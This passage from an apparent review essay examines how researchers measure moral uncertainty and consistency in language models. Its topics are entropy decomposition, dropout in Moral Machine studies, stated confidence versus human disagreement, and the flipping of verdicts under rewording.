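| Probability of choosing Case 1 | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every scenario | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 on half, 0.01 on the rest | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 on every scenario | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first model is evenly split on every dilemma. The second could follow a utilitarian rule and almost always save the larger group, which is in Case 2 half the time. It puts nearly all its probability on one case in each dilemma, yet its total entropy is as high as the first model's. The third picks whichever case comes first, a bias that rewording tests measure more directly.

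So only conditional entropy measures how undecided a model is about individual dilemmas. Mutual information measures how much its answers change from one dilemma to the next, so it can be high even for a model with a credence of 1 in a single moral theory. It also depends on the mix of scenarios. If the larger group were always in Case 1, the committed utilitarian's mutual information would drop to zero without any change in the model.

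This reading assumes that Y is the case number. Kwon and colleagues call Y only "the label", but this seems the most likely meaning because they extract probabilities for case numbers. If Y were instead the group that the model spares, the utilitarian would have a total entropy of 0.08 on the dilemmas about numbers.

### What dropout changed

To make the models less certain, Kwon and colleagues used dropout, which randomly disables some of a network's internal connections. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but the researchers applied it while the models were answering. They applied it at rates of 5 and 10 percent to the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

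Total entropy rose with the dropout rate, almost entirely because mutual information rose, while conditional entropy hardly changed. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence makes a model's choices more like people's, but their decomposition doesn't show that overconfidence fell, because the models were on average about as confident on individual dilemmas as before. Changes in distance from human preferences correlated significantly with changes in mutual information, but not with changes in total or conditional entropy.

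Mutual information can rise when the case a model prefers starts to vary across dilemmas. For example, a model that gives Case 1 a probability of 0.9 on every dilemma has total and conditional entropies of 0.47 and mutual information of 0. If dropout makes it give 0.9 to Case 1 on half the dilemmas and 0.9 to Case 2 on the other half, total entropy rises to 1, conditional entropy stays at 0.47, and mutual information rises to 0.53. The study found the same pattern of changes.

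One explanation is that dropout weakened a bias toward the first case, so the model's answer now depends on who will die. But if the model sees each dilemma only once, the random deletions could also be pushing it toward Case 1 on some dilemmas and Case 2 on others, regardless of content. The formula would count this noise as information about the scenario. Running every dilemma many times with different deletions would distinguish between the two explanations. The paper doesn't report such runs. It mentions the quantity they would estimate, the mutual information between a model's answer and its parameters for a fixed scenario, but doesn't measure it.

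### Distance from human choices

Kwon and colleagues compare models with people using the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability of sparing a group when one factor changes, averaged over the others. For age, Awad and colleagues put the human effect at 0.49, meaning that people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the elderly. Each model has nine such effects, as do people, and the distance between them is

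L₂ = √(Σ (human effect − model effect)²), summed over the nine factors.

At a dropout rate of 10 percent, this distance fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one.

| Model | No dropout | 10 percent dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.300 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.379 | 1.428 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.170 | 1.291 |

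As a baseline, a model that flipped a coin would have an effect of zero on every factor, so its distance from people would be the square root of the sum of the squared human effects, or roughly 1.1 going by Awad and colleagues' chart. Without dropout, 22 of the 32 models were further from people than this.

Some of the models may have misread the question. Kwon and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B tended to save the smaller group before dropout was applied. Takemoto found the same tendency in PaLM 2 and asked it for reasons. It often answered "Because this will result in the death of fewer people", even though its choice would kill more.

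For a model like that, noise alone reduces the distance, because random answers pull every effect toward zero. Noise can also reduce the distance for a model whose preferences run in the same direction as people's but are stronger. A model that always spares the young has an age effect of 1, which is 0.51 away from the human figure. If 30 percent of its answers became random, the effect would fall to 0.7 and the gap to 0.21, even though the model had learned nothing about human morality.

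Takemoto had already found that models' preferences were often stronger than people's, and the sampling settings probably contribute to this. For the mixed dilemmas, Kwon and colleagues let the models write out their answers. They sampled the 18 Llama and Qwen models at a temperature of 0.6, and only from the most likely tokens that together had 90 percent of the probability. If the choice comes down to one token, these settings turn any preference stronger than about 79/21 into 100/0. The study therefore measures uncertainty from the full probabilities, but measures similarity to humans from choices with much of that uncertainty removed.

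Noise may not explain all of the improvement. With dropout, Qwen3-8B shifted toward saving more people, and random answers alone wouldn't account for that shift if the model's preference actually reversed. The improvement also largely persisted when the researchers relabeled the cases as options A and B, although its size changed a lot. For Llama-3.2-3B, the fall in distance shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. For Qwen2.5-3B, it grew from 0.29 to 0.53 according to the paper's text, but the main table gives the original fall as 0.50.

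The researchers also had three annotators judge 100 question-and-answer pairs without knowing which version of Qwen3-1.7B had produced them. With dropout, the mean squared difference between the model's choices and the annotators' average fell from 0.369 to 0.263, but predicting 50 percent for every pair would have done better still, scoring at most 0.25. A more informative control would replace a matching share of each model's answers with coin flips and check whether dropout still improves agreement.

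### Is matching people a sign of apt uncertainty?

Even if dropout makes models choose more like people, this wouldn't show that the models are uncertain about the right dilemmas. In a choice between young and old, an effect of 0.49 means people spare the young about 75 percent of the time. Like the splits in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, that split could reflect disagreement between people who are each certain. Awad and colleagues point out that a participant could follow a rule as simple as never letting the car swerve.

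A model could also match all nine human effects exactly and have zero conditional entropy. It might choose with a probability of 0 or 1 in every dilemma, sparing the young in most of them and the old when enough other factors favor them. Its effects would equal the human ones if it spared each group in the right proportion of dilemmas.

It is also unclear why a model's uncertainty should match this particular average. The participants chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what societies want. They found three clusters of countries with different preferences, and the preference for sparing the young is much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Participants on average also preferred to spare executives over homeless people, so a model that ignored social status would score as less aligned.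 Kwon and colleagues leave open whether models should copy human judgments at all.

### The forced answer

The prompt asks for a one-word answer on which case is "better for autonomous driving," which a model could take as a question about traffic law or car design. The answer also already starts with "Case," which makes it hard for the model to decline, so the 98.4 percent figure shows only that a number usually follows that word. Without this prefix, Takemoto got valid answers about 80 percent of the time from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and almost never from the 13-billion-parameter version.

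The one-token readout also leaves the model no room to reason before answering. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations and found that those with extended reasoning were closer to human preferences. In the fitted results, reasoning reduced the distance by about 30 percent for a model with one billion parameters and 9 percent for one with a hundred billion. This suggests that the probability of the first token may differ from that of the answer a model would reach after reasoning. It doesn't show that reasoning improves moral judgment, because the comparison uses the same human averages.

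*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six models the option of escalating a Moral Machine case instead of deciding it. They escalated between 68 and 100 percent of the time, which the paper interprets as appropriate uncertainty about dilemmas with no objectively correct answer. A general habit of avoiding life-and-death decisions would produce the same rates. Mistral Small escalated every case in one version of the test, so we can't tell from those escalations which dilemmas were harder for it.

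## Asking models how confident they are and how much people disagree

Inferring a model's uncertainty from its choices or token probabilities takes a lot of interpretation. Researchers can also ask the model directly how sure it is, and the number or phrase it gives is its stated confidence. Moral questions have no answer key, though, so it isn't obvious what a stated confidence of 5 out of 7 should predict.

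*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with human ratings of 144 short moral scenarios. Half of the scenarios came from earlier psychology studies, and the researchers wrote the other half by changing morally relevant details, such as how much harm an act caused or whether it was intentional. The 727 participants matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They rated each scenario from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), judging what someone had done rather than choosing between two actions in a dilemma.

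GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 each got a prompt with five questions about every scenario:

1. How unethical or ethical is it, from −4 to 4?
2. How confusing would people find the wording, from 1 to 7?
3. How much would people's ratings vary, from 1 to 7?
4. What would the standard deviation of people's ratings be?
5. How confident are you in your answer to question 1, from 1 to 7?

A second dataset came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asked people in 32 countries about family life and gender roles. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B estimated the average answer to each question and gave their confidence in the estimate.

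On the 144 scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and up to 0.97 for GPT-5. Qwen-3-32B, which rated the scenarios but didn't report its confidence, was in the same range. These correlations overstate the models' accuracy, because a model that doubled every human rating would still have a perfect correlation. GPT-5's mean squared error was 1.00, so it typically missed the human average by about a point. By comparison, two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 points on average.

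### What a confidence score might measure

A model that reports low confidence in a moral rating might be morally uncertain, meaning unsure which answer is right. It might instead be predicting that its rating is far from the human average, or it might have learned that people disagree about such cases, but neither of these is moral uncertainty.

A model's confidence and the disagreement it predicts among people can vary independently. Suppose half of a sample rates an act −4 and the other half rates it 4. The average is 0, and people disagree as much as the scale allows. A model that predicted this split exactly would report no uncertainty about the average, and it could also report certainty that the act is wrong. For an unfamiliar local custom, a model might predict that everyone agrees but be unable to predict what rating they would give.

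The fifth question in the scenario prompt comes closest to addressing moral uncertainty, because it concerns the model's own rating and doesn't mention other people. But Dillion and colleagues scored the answers by how far that rating was from the human average. A model that reported high confidence in a rating far from the American average would count as overconfident even if its rating were right. The family survey is a fairer test, because the models had to estimate the human average and then report their confidence in that estimate.

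### Confidence followed disagreement more than error

If stated confidence is informative, it should be lower where people disagree more or where the model's error is larger, so the correlations in the first two rows below should be negative. In the last two rows, good predictions give positive correlations.

| Correlation between | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and human disagreement | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.44 |
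| Confidence and the model's error | −0.21 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Predicted variation and human disagreement | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Predicted standard deviation and human disagreement | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Human disagreement here is the standard deviation of people's ratings. All three models were less confident where people disagreed more, but only GPT-3.5's confidence was useful for predicting its errors. GPT-4o-mini was further from the human average when it was more confident.

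The models predicted disagreement better when the prompt asked about it directly, but GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation still explain only about 28 percent of the variance in disagreement across scenarios (the square of the 0.53 correlation). Dillion and colleagues call these associations moderate and say the estimates were often inaccurate.

The link between confidence and disagreement may also be weaker than it looks. The model answered the confidence question last, after writing two estimates of how much people would disagree, so it could have based its confidence on those estimates. Asking the confidence question in a separate prompt would test this.

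The rating scale also limits how much people can disagree about extreme acts. If the average rating is m, the standard deviation can't exceed √((4 − m)(m + 4)). An act with an average of −3.9 therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.89, compared with about 1.35 for the typical scenario in the study. A model that was simply more confident about extreme acts would seem to recognize disagreement without estimating it. Dillion and colleagues don't report a check for this.

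In the family survey, the confidence prompt didn't ask about disagreement, so earlier answers can't explain the link between confidence and disagreement. Across questions and countries, the two still correlated at −0.41 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only at −0.15 for GPT-4.1. Confidence correlated with error at −0.22 for Llama and −0.04 for GPT-4.1. When the models estimated averages for all 32 countries together, GPT-4.1 was more confident on the questions where it was further off, with a correlation of 0.35, while Llama's was −0.39. An unfair target can't explain GPT-4.1's poor result, since the question stated exactly what to estimate.

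GPT-4.1 did better in one respect, because its estimates tended to be closer to the truth in countries where its average confidence was higher (the correlation between confidence and error was −0.42). Its average confidence therefore gave some indication of which countries it could predict well, even though its confidence in a particular answer was nearly useless.

### Why repeated answers missed the disagreement

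Researchers often estimate how much people disagree by asking a model the same question many times and treating each answer as if it came from a different person. Dillion and colleagues tested this method by collecting 500 ratings of each scenario from each model at a temperature of 1. They compared these ratings with the models' answers when asked directly for either the proportion of people who would choose each rating or the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. They used the mean and standard deviation to build a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the ends of the scale.

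One of their measures of fit was the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(r) − q(r)|, summed over the nine ratings r,

where p(r) is the share of people who chose a rating and q(r) is the share that the model's answers imply. It is the fraction of responses that would have to move to another rating to make the two distributions match.

| Total variation distance from human ratings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
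|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 repeated ratings | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Requested mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Requested proportions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Repeated sampling did worst for every model. Asking for proportions worked very well for GPT-5 but poorly for Qwen-3-32B, which gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

We would expect distances this large from a model that hardly varies its answer. If 40 percent of people choose the most popular rating and a model gives that rating all 500 times, the distance is 0.60. Dillion and colleagues point out that models often repeat similar answers even at a high temperature.

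The prompt was also only an instruction to rate the scenario, with no mention of other people, so there was no particular reason for the spread of the model's answers to match the spread of opinion in the United States.

Repeated sampling still did worst in the family survey, which used a better prompt that told the models to answer as one randomly selected participant. For the 32 countries together, GPT-4.1's distance was 0.52 with repeated sampling and 0.13 when asked for proportions. One likely reason is that the model gave its best guess every time. If 60 percent of people agree with a statement, "agree" is the best guess for any randomly chosen person, and a model that always gives that answer will produce 100 percent agreement.

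Giving Llama the age, sex, religion and other details of real participants helped somewhat, as its distance fell from 0.55 to 0.37. Asking for proportions gave a lower distance of 0.24.

When asked how much people disagree, GPT-5 gave a much more accurate picture than its own repeated ratings did. So a model can make the same choice repeatedly in a survey such as MoralChoice and still predict that people will be divided over the scenario.

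It is less clear how well the models could predict *which* scenarios divide people, because nearly any realistic spread would beat 500 almost identical answers. A useful baseline would combine each model's estimate of the mean with the same standard deviation, say 1.35, for every scenario. If that did about as well, most of the improvement would come from assuming that people generally disagree a bit. Dillion and colleagues don't report this comparison.

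Predicting disagreement also doesn't require moral uncertainty. Someone can know that half the country rejects her view of abortion and still be certain she is right. Some philosophers think that disagreement with equally thoughtful people should make her less sure. On that view, a model could reasonably lower its confidence where people are divided, but a correlation between its confidence and human agreement doesn't show that it reasoned this way.

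### What calibration can mean without an answer key

When questions have known answers, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 75 percent of the answers it gives with 75 percent confidence should be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses four-option questions with known answers. The researchers showed each model its answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which they converted to probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. They found that confidence reflected the model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer was correct.

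A confidence score from 1 to 7 can't be calibrated in this sense, because a score of 5 doesn't specify how often the rating should be right. The correlations that Dillion and colleagues report are a weaker test of whether higher confidence goes with smaller errors. To test calibration against human averages, one could ask a model for ranges that it thinks have an 80 percent chance of containing the average, then count how often they do.

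One could also compare a model's probabilities with the proportions of people who choose each action, as Sauter and Schirmer did with their MoralChoice scenarios. One of their measures was cross-entropy:

CE = −Σ h(a) · log q(a), summed over the two actions,

where h(a) is the share of people who choose an action and q(a) is the model's probability of choosing it. If people split 70/30, a model with the same split scores 0.88 bits, the best possible result. A model that chooses the majority's action 99 percent of the time scores 2.00, although it agrees with the majority just as the first model does. Sauter and Schirmer accordingly found that models with high agreement weren't always well calibrated. But this standard rewards a model for being as divided as the public, and as with the Moral Machine averages, it is unclear why a model should be.

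A third approach treats confidence as a prediction of what the model will say if asked again. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected the data for this in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models 1,613 scenarios in which two values conflict, and 40 short descriptions of people, asking how similar the model was to each person. They repeated every question ten times and asked for confidence from 0 to 1 after each response.

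Mistral-7B gave the same answer all ten times for each of the 40 descriptions, while GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every one. But in the scenarios, GLM4-9B never changed the action it chose, while Llama-3-8B changed its action in 29 percent of them. Du and colleagues conclude that this randomness doesn't always correlate with stated confidence.

The measure of instability is strict, since one different answer out of ten counts as much as an even split. A model with a 90 percent chance of choosing its preferred action each time would change its answer at least once in ten tries on 65 percent of two-option questions (1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰). If it reported a confidence of 0.9, that would be accurate, yet it would still look unstable on most questions. Comparing confidence with the share of answers that match the most common one would be fairer. Even perfect calibration of this kind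 would only show that the model can predict its own answers, which could all be wrong.

Cases that nearly everyone finds obvious, like braking for a pedestrian, could serve as a partial answer key. Almost anyone would consider a model badly calibrated if it often got them wrong while reporting high confidence. But good results on these cases would be weak evidence of good calibration on contested dilemmas, where there is no agreement to check against.

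### Does confidence fall when moral considerations conflict?

Researchers can also test stated confidence without knowing the right answer. If it measures moral uncertainty, it should usually be lower when moral considerations conflict.

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, collected suitable data, though for a different purpose. They used 12 stories with four versions each. In one story, guerrillas have kidnapped a journalist, and a president must decide whether to pay the ransom. The guerrillas will spend it either on weapons that will kill many people or on food for their families. In two versions, the question is whether it is acceptable to approve the payment, and in the other two, whether it is acceptable to veto it. A moral norm favors saving the journalist, so the norm and the consequences conflict when the money will buy weapons and agree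 when it will buy food.

Three models answered yes or no and rated their certainty from 1 to 7. The results below average the published figures for the two versions with a conflict and for the two without. They come from prompts that told the model nobody could observe its decision.

| Average certainty | Norm and consequences agree | Norm and consequences conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 4.0 | 4.6 |
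| Llama3-8B | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

None of the models was less certain when there was a conflict. When the prompt mentioned two observers, only DeepSeek-R1 was less certain in the conflict cases, with a certainty of 5.9 compared with 6.1 in the others.

The scores may still be meaningful. Wu and Deng also estimated how much norms and consequences affected the yes-or-no answers, and consequences had almost no effect. A model that gives no weight to consequences has no conflict to be unsure about. This explanation fits Qwen-1.5-14B less well. It rejected every action that a norm prohibited, yet its average certainty was only 4.0 when the action would have done more good than harm, and it fell to 3.2 when the action would have done more harm than good, which gave the model more reason to say no.

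Small models may give high confidence scores by default. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are correct. Llama3-8B's averages, all between 6 and 6.5, fit that pattern. High stated confidence is therefore weak evidence of firm moral views, but *The Convergent Ethics of AI?* (Coleman, Neuman and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on confidence measures to conclude that six leading models make decisive ethical judgments.

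A model can give a confidence rating without making a judgment. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) coded 31 of the model's responses to moral dilemmas. All 31 included a confidence rating, but in some the model never chose an action.

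## Whether moral verdicts survive rewording and reordering

Swapping the order of a dilemma's two options or changing a label from "Case 1" to "(A)" doesn't change the dilemma. If a model's verdict changes anyway, something other than the moral considerations caused the change, so no rule for weighing moral theories can explain it. MoralChoice's six question forms revealed some of this instability, and other researchers have since tested many more variations.

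### Unbalanced options in the Moral Machine dilemmas

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first repeated Takemoto's Moral Machine experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They generated 50,000 dilemmas with his method and got virtually identical results. They then found that his code had split the groups unevenly between the two options. In the dilemmas about age, choosing Case 1 spared the older group 6,385 times and the younger group 2,071 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor the old by 51 percentage points, which is about as large as the human preference for the young.

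The counts for species, number of lives, social status, fitness and gender were similarly uneven. Passengers always appeared in one option and pedestrians in the other, so a preference for passengers could not be distinguished from a preference for that option. Swerving and staying on course were also each always tied to the same option.

How much this distorts the results depends on the model and the labels. In the repeat of the original experiment, Llama 2's valid answers split 53/47 in favor of Case 1, and a lean of that size would by itself create an age effect of only about 0.03. But when Oh and Demberg relabeled the options (A) and (B), nearly all of its valid answers were (B), and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed. Takemoto used the unbalanced dilemmas when he compared models with people and found that models often have stronger preferences.

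Oh and Demberg corrected the code so that each group was equally likely to appear in either option, and tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99 and 96 percent of dilemmas. Because the dilemmas were balanced, this habit no longer looked like a moral preference, and the effects for many factors were close to zero. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B had more consistent preferences, but these differed substantially from those Takemoto reported.

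### Sixteen versions of one question

The researchers next gave four open models 16 versions of each balanced dilemma, using eight templates, each with "Case" labels and with letters. The templates swapped the labels or the text of the options, changed the punctuation between sections, turned the instruction into a question, or asked which case was "better for you". One discouraged refusals by adding "Never ever start your response with 'I'".

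| Model | Average flip rate, "Case" labels | Average flip rate, letters | Same choice in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

The flip rate is the share of dilemmas in which the model chose a different option than in the original version. For Llama-3.1-70B, changing the punctuation flipped about 11 percent of choices, using letters instead of "Case" flipped 20 percent, and swapping the labels flipped 37 percent. Oh and Demberg sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 and don't report how often an identical prompt produced a different choice, so part of that 11 percent may be sampling noise.

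Mistral-7B's flips are probably due to a bias toward one position on the page. Swapping the labels while leaving the text in place changed 10 percent of its choices, and swapping the text changed 78 percent. Oh and Demberg attribute the flips to a bias toward one label, but that would cause flips in both tests, whereas a position bias would cause them only when the text moved, which fits the results better.

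They also measured flips in dilemmas that differ on a single factor. For these, they compared three versions at a time and counted a flip unless all three verdicts matched. A model that chose by coin toss would flip 75 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's average flip rates were 16 percent for humans against pets, 22 percent for more lives against fewer, 45 percent for social status, 59 percent for both age and fitness, and 70 percent for gender.

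Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason morally about such dilemmas. That seems too strong for Llama-3.1-70B. It mostly kept to its choices when the options differed in the number of lives at stake. It was close to random when they differed in gender, but a model with no preference between men and women would have no stable choice to give. A model that maximized expected choiceworthiness with some noise would also change its choice more often when the options were nearly equal.

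A control experiment supports this reading for Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers wrote scenarios in which one option kills people and the other spares them all. The model picked the harmless option 99 percent of the time with "Case" labels and 94 percent with letters, so it understood the task. But it picked that option in every version for only 65 percent of scenarios. Its accuracy was lowest, at 79 percent, when (B) was listed before (A). Llama-2-7B was right 51 percent of the time with letters, no better than guessing, so its flips in the real dilemmas are weak evidence about its moral views.

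### Everyday conflicts retold

Longer stories give a model more information than a choice between two groups of pedestrians. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or that the model couldn't tell.

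Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't one of the four, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two dealt with point of view: one retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon. The other six added a short persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

The researchers separately varied how they asked for the verdict (the protocol). They requested the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), or gave the model the post with no instructions.

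| Verdicts that changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference among three identical runs | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| New point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
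| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

Surface edits seem to have had a small effect beyond the variation between identical runs, most clearly for GPT-4.1. The paper treats the effect as noise because verdicts changed in 7.5 percent of cases after surface edits, below the 8.3 percent for identical runs. But the 8.3 percent includes any disagreement among three runs, while the 7.5 percent is how often one new answer differed from the most common of three. One more identical run would probably have differed from the most common verdict in 3 to 6 percent of posts.

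The protocol figures need more caution. They come from 100 unedited posts per model, so each model's rate could be off by as much as 10 percentage points. The researchers also chose the sample so that GPT-4.1's verdicts fell equally into four categories. In the full dataset, 56 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The protocol sample therefore has a larger share of the less stable verdicts, which would raise its flip rates even if protocol mattered no more than wording. The paper's claim that protocol dominates every other factor is stronger than this comparison supports.

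Another weakness of the 55 percent in the last row is that, without instructions, the models mostly offered advice, which the researchers used another model to translate into a verdict. When two people did the same for 100 responses, they agreed only 66 percent of the time. Still, the models withheld a verdict on 21 percent of unedited posts, and the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator dropped from 38 to 9 percent. Some of the blame in forced-choice tests may therefore appear only because the models were asked for a verdict.

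Four reasoning models did little better, with a flip rate of 19.4 percent across protocols. Three of them exposed their reasoning, and the researchers checked it for places where the model reconsidered its verdict. When a model reconsidered under all three protocols, its verdicts agreed 38 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when it never reconsidered. This suggests that reconsidering is more a sign of a hard case than a way to make verdicts stable.

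### Steady answers to an identical question

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can identify some of the verdicts that will flip when the question is reworded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the entropy of each model's repeated verdicts on 200 posts, and verdicts with higher entropy flipped more often after rewording. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the main analysis, although the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71.

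Repeating the same prompt also misses many verdicts that depend on wording. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times out of three on 96 percent of posts, yet 17 percent of its verdicts changed when the point of view did. If the model chose a moral theory at random for each answer, with fixed credences, its answers to one version would vary as much as its answers to different versions. Random choice could produce this result only if the credences shifted with the narration, which would itself be a wording effect.

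In an earlier study, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared agreement within and between models. They gave 10,826 posts from the forum to seven older models, three times each (twice for GPT-4). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

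Self-agreement was 0.89 for Claude Haiku and 0.85 for GPT-4, but only 0.37 for Llama 2. Agreement between models was much lower, at 0.31 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku. Mistral-7B had fairly high self-agreement, at 0.71, but disagreed systematically with every other model because it blamed both parties or neither in three quarters of posts. High self-agreement can therefore result from a tendency to pick certain verdicts regardless of the story.

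However, when the larger commercial models gave a verdict more consistently across repetitions, a larger share of the forum's commenters tended to give it too.

### Which changes should matter?

Hardly anyone would defend a moral verdict that depends on the order of the options. But adding a sentence like "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" could reasonably change who deserves blame, because it's evidence of a pattern of behavior. To separate such cases, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva expect verdicts to stay the same after surface edits and changes in point of view, but not necessarily after persuasive cues are added. They concede that a change in narration can affect how deliberate an act seems, or how close the people involved seem to be, and that this may matter morally.

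A reader may also have good reason to trust the two versions differently, because people tend to flatter themselves when they tell their own stories. A careful judge might therefore discount a first-person account and take a third-person one at face value. Retelling the story doesn't change whether the narrator wronged someone, but it does change the evidence about it, so a verdict that shifts for this reason reflects factual uncertainty rather than moral uncertainty.

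Some edits changed more than their category suggests. The first-person version replaced the forum's usual question with "Am I at fault?", but a person can be at fault without being an asshole. One surface edit deleted a woman's age, height and weight from a post about body image. In another post, an ex-boyfriend had said after the breakup that the narrator could keep his old gaming chair, but the third-person excerpt printed in the paper omits the breakup. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict, but that judgment depends heavily on what counts as the core.

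Moral theories disagree about whether a rewording changes anything morally relevant. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. An edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. The edit should not change the verdict if only the consequences of his remark matter, but his certainty might count against him if his attitude toward her matters as well. Treating the two versions as equivalent therefore assumes an answer to a moral question about which the model may be uncertain.

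An alternative is to use people's reactions to decide which changes matter. When Sauter and Schirmer did this with their altered MoralChoice scenarios, several models, including Llama-3.1-70B, shifted as people did on one kind of change but diverged strongly from them on another. This comparison would identify a model that responds to the wrong things by human standards, but the average human response may itself be wrong.

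People can also help identify bad test items. Dillion and colleagues found that models agreed more closely with people on scenarios that people found clear, and that models could predict which scenarios people would find confusing. A flip on a garbled rewrite may therefore reflect the rewrite more than the model. Neither Oh and Demberg nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva report asking a sample of people to judge the reworded dilemmas, so they can't say how often human verdicts would have flipped.

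### Prepackaged cases without an answer key

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 45 of them, the researchers paid some attention to how the presentation of a scenario affects the answer, for instance by varying the order of questions. In only 28 did they assess whether verdicts were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

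The survey's main criticism is that nearly all the papers use prepackaged scenarios, in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. It found only one paper that made a model find those facts in a raw stream of information. Snoswell and colleagues compare prepackaging to doing 99 percent of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. This is a problem for testing aggregation rules because the choice of facts partly determines which moral theories apply. If a scenario mentions a promise but leaves out the promisee's feelings, for example, the verdict may depend more on the scenario writer's selection of facts than on the model's credences.

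The second complaint is that in 52 of the 69 papers, researchers scored verdicts against a ground truth, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that no ground truth exists outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Averaging or polling people's judgments doesn't help, since different methods of combining them give different answers and some give inconsistent ones, as majority voting did for the manager with three job candidates. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to ask whether a model's verdicts are within reasonable bounds, come with adequate justifications, and stay consistent across morally similar cases.

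Testing an aggregation rule doesn't require knowing which verdict is morally correct, because the rule's prediction comes from the model's own credences and values. The test still requires consistent verdicts across morally similar cases, and deciding which cases are morally similar reopens the dispute over which changes matter.

### What instability costs a test of the rules

Suppose researchers give a model 100 two-option dilemmas, each in a single wording. On every dilemma, the model would give one verdict in 80 percent of equivalent wordings and the opposite verdict in the other 20 percent. Its majority verdicts match the expected-choiceworthiness rule on all 100 dilemmas and the favorite-theory rule on 70.

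The test would credit the first rule with about 80 matches, although it is right every time. The favorite-theory rule would get 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62, because some of the flips land on its predictions by accident. The true gap of 30 points has shrunk to 18. In general, if a share e of wordings gives the wrong answer,

measured match rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true match rate,

so the gap between any two rules shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. On a single dilemma where the rules disagree, the verdict favors the correct rule by only 4 to 1.

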